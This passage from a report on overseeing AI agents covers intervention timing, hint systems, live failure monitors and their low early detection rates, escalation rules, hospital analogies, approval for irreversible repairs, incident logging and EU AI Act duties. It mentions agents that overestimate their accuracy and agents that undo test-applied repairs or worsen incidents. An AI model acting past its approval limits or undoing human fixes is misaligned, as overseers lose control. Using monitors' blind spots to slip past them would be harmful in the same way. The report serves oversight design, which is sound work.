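On the research questions, nearly all the damage came from interrupting agents in their first two steps, when they were about to succeed. Waiting until after step 5 to help worked about as well as the trained model at its best setting. This further supports waiting briefly when the error is doing little damage.

More specific help has done better. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe Sentry, a system that diagnoses the agent's problem and gives it a few lessons from similar past repairs. They made two copies of each of 200 runs when Sentry was about to offer this help, then gave it to one copy and let the other continue alone. The agent got past its immediate problem in 60.5% of the helped copies and 33.5% of the others. The helped copy's final score was higher in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

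The same model ran the agent and judged whether it had got past the problem, so the final scores are more reliable evidence than those judgments. Sentry also depended on checking whether the agent needed help. Without that check, the average score on a shopping test fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 the agent achieved with no help.

*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from everyday work. It tested automatic hints for coding agents at Meta. A judge model rated the agent as having recovered in 91% of runs with a single hint, but there was no comparison with similar runs that got no hint. In a 15-day randomised test, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session when hints were on. This is a real saving, though much smaller than the 91% suggests. Some hints also arrived after the agent had already recovered.

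### When to stop a repair

A long repair is a warning sign, but length alone is a poor reason to stop it automatically. In coding runs, Zhao and colleagues found a median length of five steps for successful repairs and 12 for failed ones. Suppose that half of all repairs succeed, and that successful and failed repairs each end at a constant rate consistent with those medians. A repair still under way after five steps then has a 40% chance of succeeding. The chance falls to 27% after 12 steps and 17% after 20. At 12 steps, a person should therefore check the agent's diagnosis instead of simply stopping the agent, unless its attempts are doing harm.

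A live monitor could in principle warn sooner, but the one Zhao and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rarely did. When it classified a run as past lock-in, it was right 82% of the time. But it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median warning came exactly at lock-in.

A late warning can still be useful because a person might be able to fix the problem even after lock-in. The typical failed run also had about 15 steps left at that point, which a person could have avoided by stopping the run.

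Half of the runs in the test were failures. Failures would be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. If only one run in ten had passed lock-in, and the monitor caught 29% of those and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest, about half of its alarms would be false.

The monitor did better when it was given the task's requirements, because many errors look like normal work to anyone who doesn't know what the user asked for. If an agent leaves out a required feature, for example, the code it writes may still look good. Giving the monitor the requirements raised the share of failures it caught from 15% to 32% when the agent had acted on a false assumption, and from 12% to 30% when the agent lacked some knowledge or skill. For obstacles such as a missing program, the share rose only from 38% to 42%, probably because error messages already revealed the problem. A person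 who oversees an agent should therefore see the user's original request as well as the log of actions.

### Can the agent decide when to ask?

An agent can also call for a person itself, but models differ widely in how readily they do so. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simple rule for when an agent should act without asking:

chance of being right ≥ 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a wrong action)

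If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking a person, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

Researchers tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told the models how accurate a simple prediction would be. Some models became more likely to act than to ask once that accuracy passed about 53%, while others still asked more than half the time when it was over 90%. Larger models were not consistently more cautious. When the models had to estimate their own accuracy, they overestimated it in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation.

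In one study, telling GPT-5-mini how serious a mistake would be and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. The study did not include the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. But no rule for when to ask a person will help with an error that the agent hasn't noticed.

### Outside help in hospitals

Hospital staff face a similar choice when a patient gets worse. *Critical Points of Risk*, a study of nurses' use of early warning scores, describes three stages at which rescue can fail: recognising the complication, relaying the information and responding. *Human factors in escalating acute ward care* notes that patients who die after a cardiac arrest often had earlier warning signs that staff did not manage properly. These cases resemble the failed agent runs in which evidence of the error was available but unused.

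Having enough staff seems to help at all three stages. In *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002), Aiken, Clarke and colleagues studied surgical patients in Pennsylvania. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death within 30 days and 7% higher odds of failure to rescue. According to *In-hospital mortality as the side effect of missed care*, a later European study also found a 7% increase in deaths.

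Hospitals with more nurses may be better in other ways too. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* partly avoids this problem by comparing each ward with its own average. Among 138,133 patients, each day with fewer registered nurses than usual was associated with a 3% higher risk of death. By contrast, *The association between nurse staffing and hospital outcomes in injured patients* found no significant link between registered nurses' hours and deaths.

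The evidence for emergency teams, which ward staff can call when a patient deteriorates, is more mixed. The MERIT trial, published in 2005, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team or carry on as before. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes four months of preparation and then six months with the teams operating. The trial found no significant reduction in the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

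One explanation is that staff rarely called the teams. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*, a single-hospital study that did find fewer deaths, reports 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, compared with 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in MERIT. But its patients had all had major surgery, so they probably needed more calls. MERIT may also have understated the benefit, because it counted a transfer to intensive care as a bad event even when the team was right to send the patient there.

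Later reviews did not settle the question. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes a Cochrane review that judged the evidence inconclusive. The review found only two suitable randomised trials, MERIT and a smaller one in which deaths fell. After a later national programme in the Netherlands, a combined measure of serious events fell. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* cites a hospital where unexpected deaths fell from 3.77 to 2.05 per 1,000 admissions after it introduced a team. Such before-and-after comparisons can't rule out the effects of other improvements over the same period.

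The staffing studies suggest limiting how many agents one person oversees. If 20 agents each raise one alarm an hour and each alarm takes five minutes to handle, that person has 100 minutes of work every hour. MERIT suggests that companies should check how often people respond to alarms before concluding that oversight doesn't work. They also shouldn't count every handover to a person as a failure, because some handovers prevent a worse outcome.

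### Repairs that make an incident worse

An agent that tries to fix a problem can leave a person with a harder one. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a blog post about software operations, predicts an incident in which agents repeatedly fail to repair a system and people join only after those attempts have made it worse. The people would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. This is only a prediction, but agents in *SecondChance* sometimes undid a repair that the test software had made for them.

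*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a study by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. When one automated system compensated for another's fault, it could put the aircraft into an unusual state that was harder for the crew to recover from. Crews sometimes took control late and abruptly, or were unsure which system was in charge. The study included only cases where something had gone wrong, so it can't show how often automatic repair causes or prevents trouble.

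A sensible precaution is to pause the agent and any automatic retries before a person starts a repair. The person should also get a list of every change the agent has made since the error, including its failed repairs.

### Which repairs need approval?

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends closer checks on an agent when the stakes are high, when its actions are hard to reverse, and when it has wide freedom to choose its tools. The paper's examples of irreversible actions are making financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages.

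The same test applies to repairs. An agent can switch a setting back and tell the user afterwards, but it should ask before it issues a refund, deletes duplicate records, writes to a customer, or restores a backup over newer work. If approval costs $2 of someone's time and a wrong repair would cost $200, the agent should act alone under DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. Models often overestimate their accuracy, so requiring approval for certain types of action is safer than relying on the agent's confidence.

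### What should incident records keep?

A record should let someone else reconstruct the error and the repair without relying on the agent's own account. It should include:

- the user's request, the versions of the model and scaffold, and the agent's permissions
- when the error happened, when evidence of it first appeared, and who or what noticed it
- every attempted repair, with the state of the affected systems before and after
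- when a person stepped in, what they did, and whether they gave control back to the agent
- the damage, the cost of the repair, and what the user was told

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) offers useful measures for the fourth item, including how often users take over and how often they return control. Companies should also record the errors that agents repair without help. Without those records, nobody can estimate how likely an agent is to repair its own error, and a company that sees only the failures will step in too often.

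### What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Most agents that edit code or fill in web forms would not count as high-risk unless a company used them for such a purpose.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.

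Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider generally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

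The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The Act sets no minimum recovery rate. Its reporting duty covers only incidents that lead to serious harm, so a provider doesn't have to report an error that the agent or a person repaired in time.
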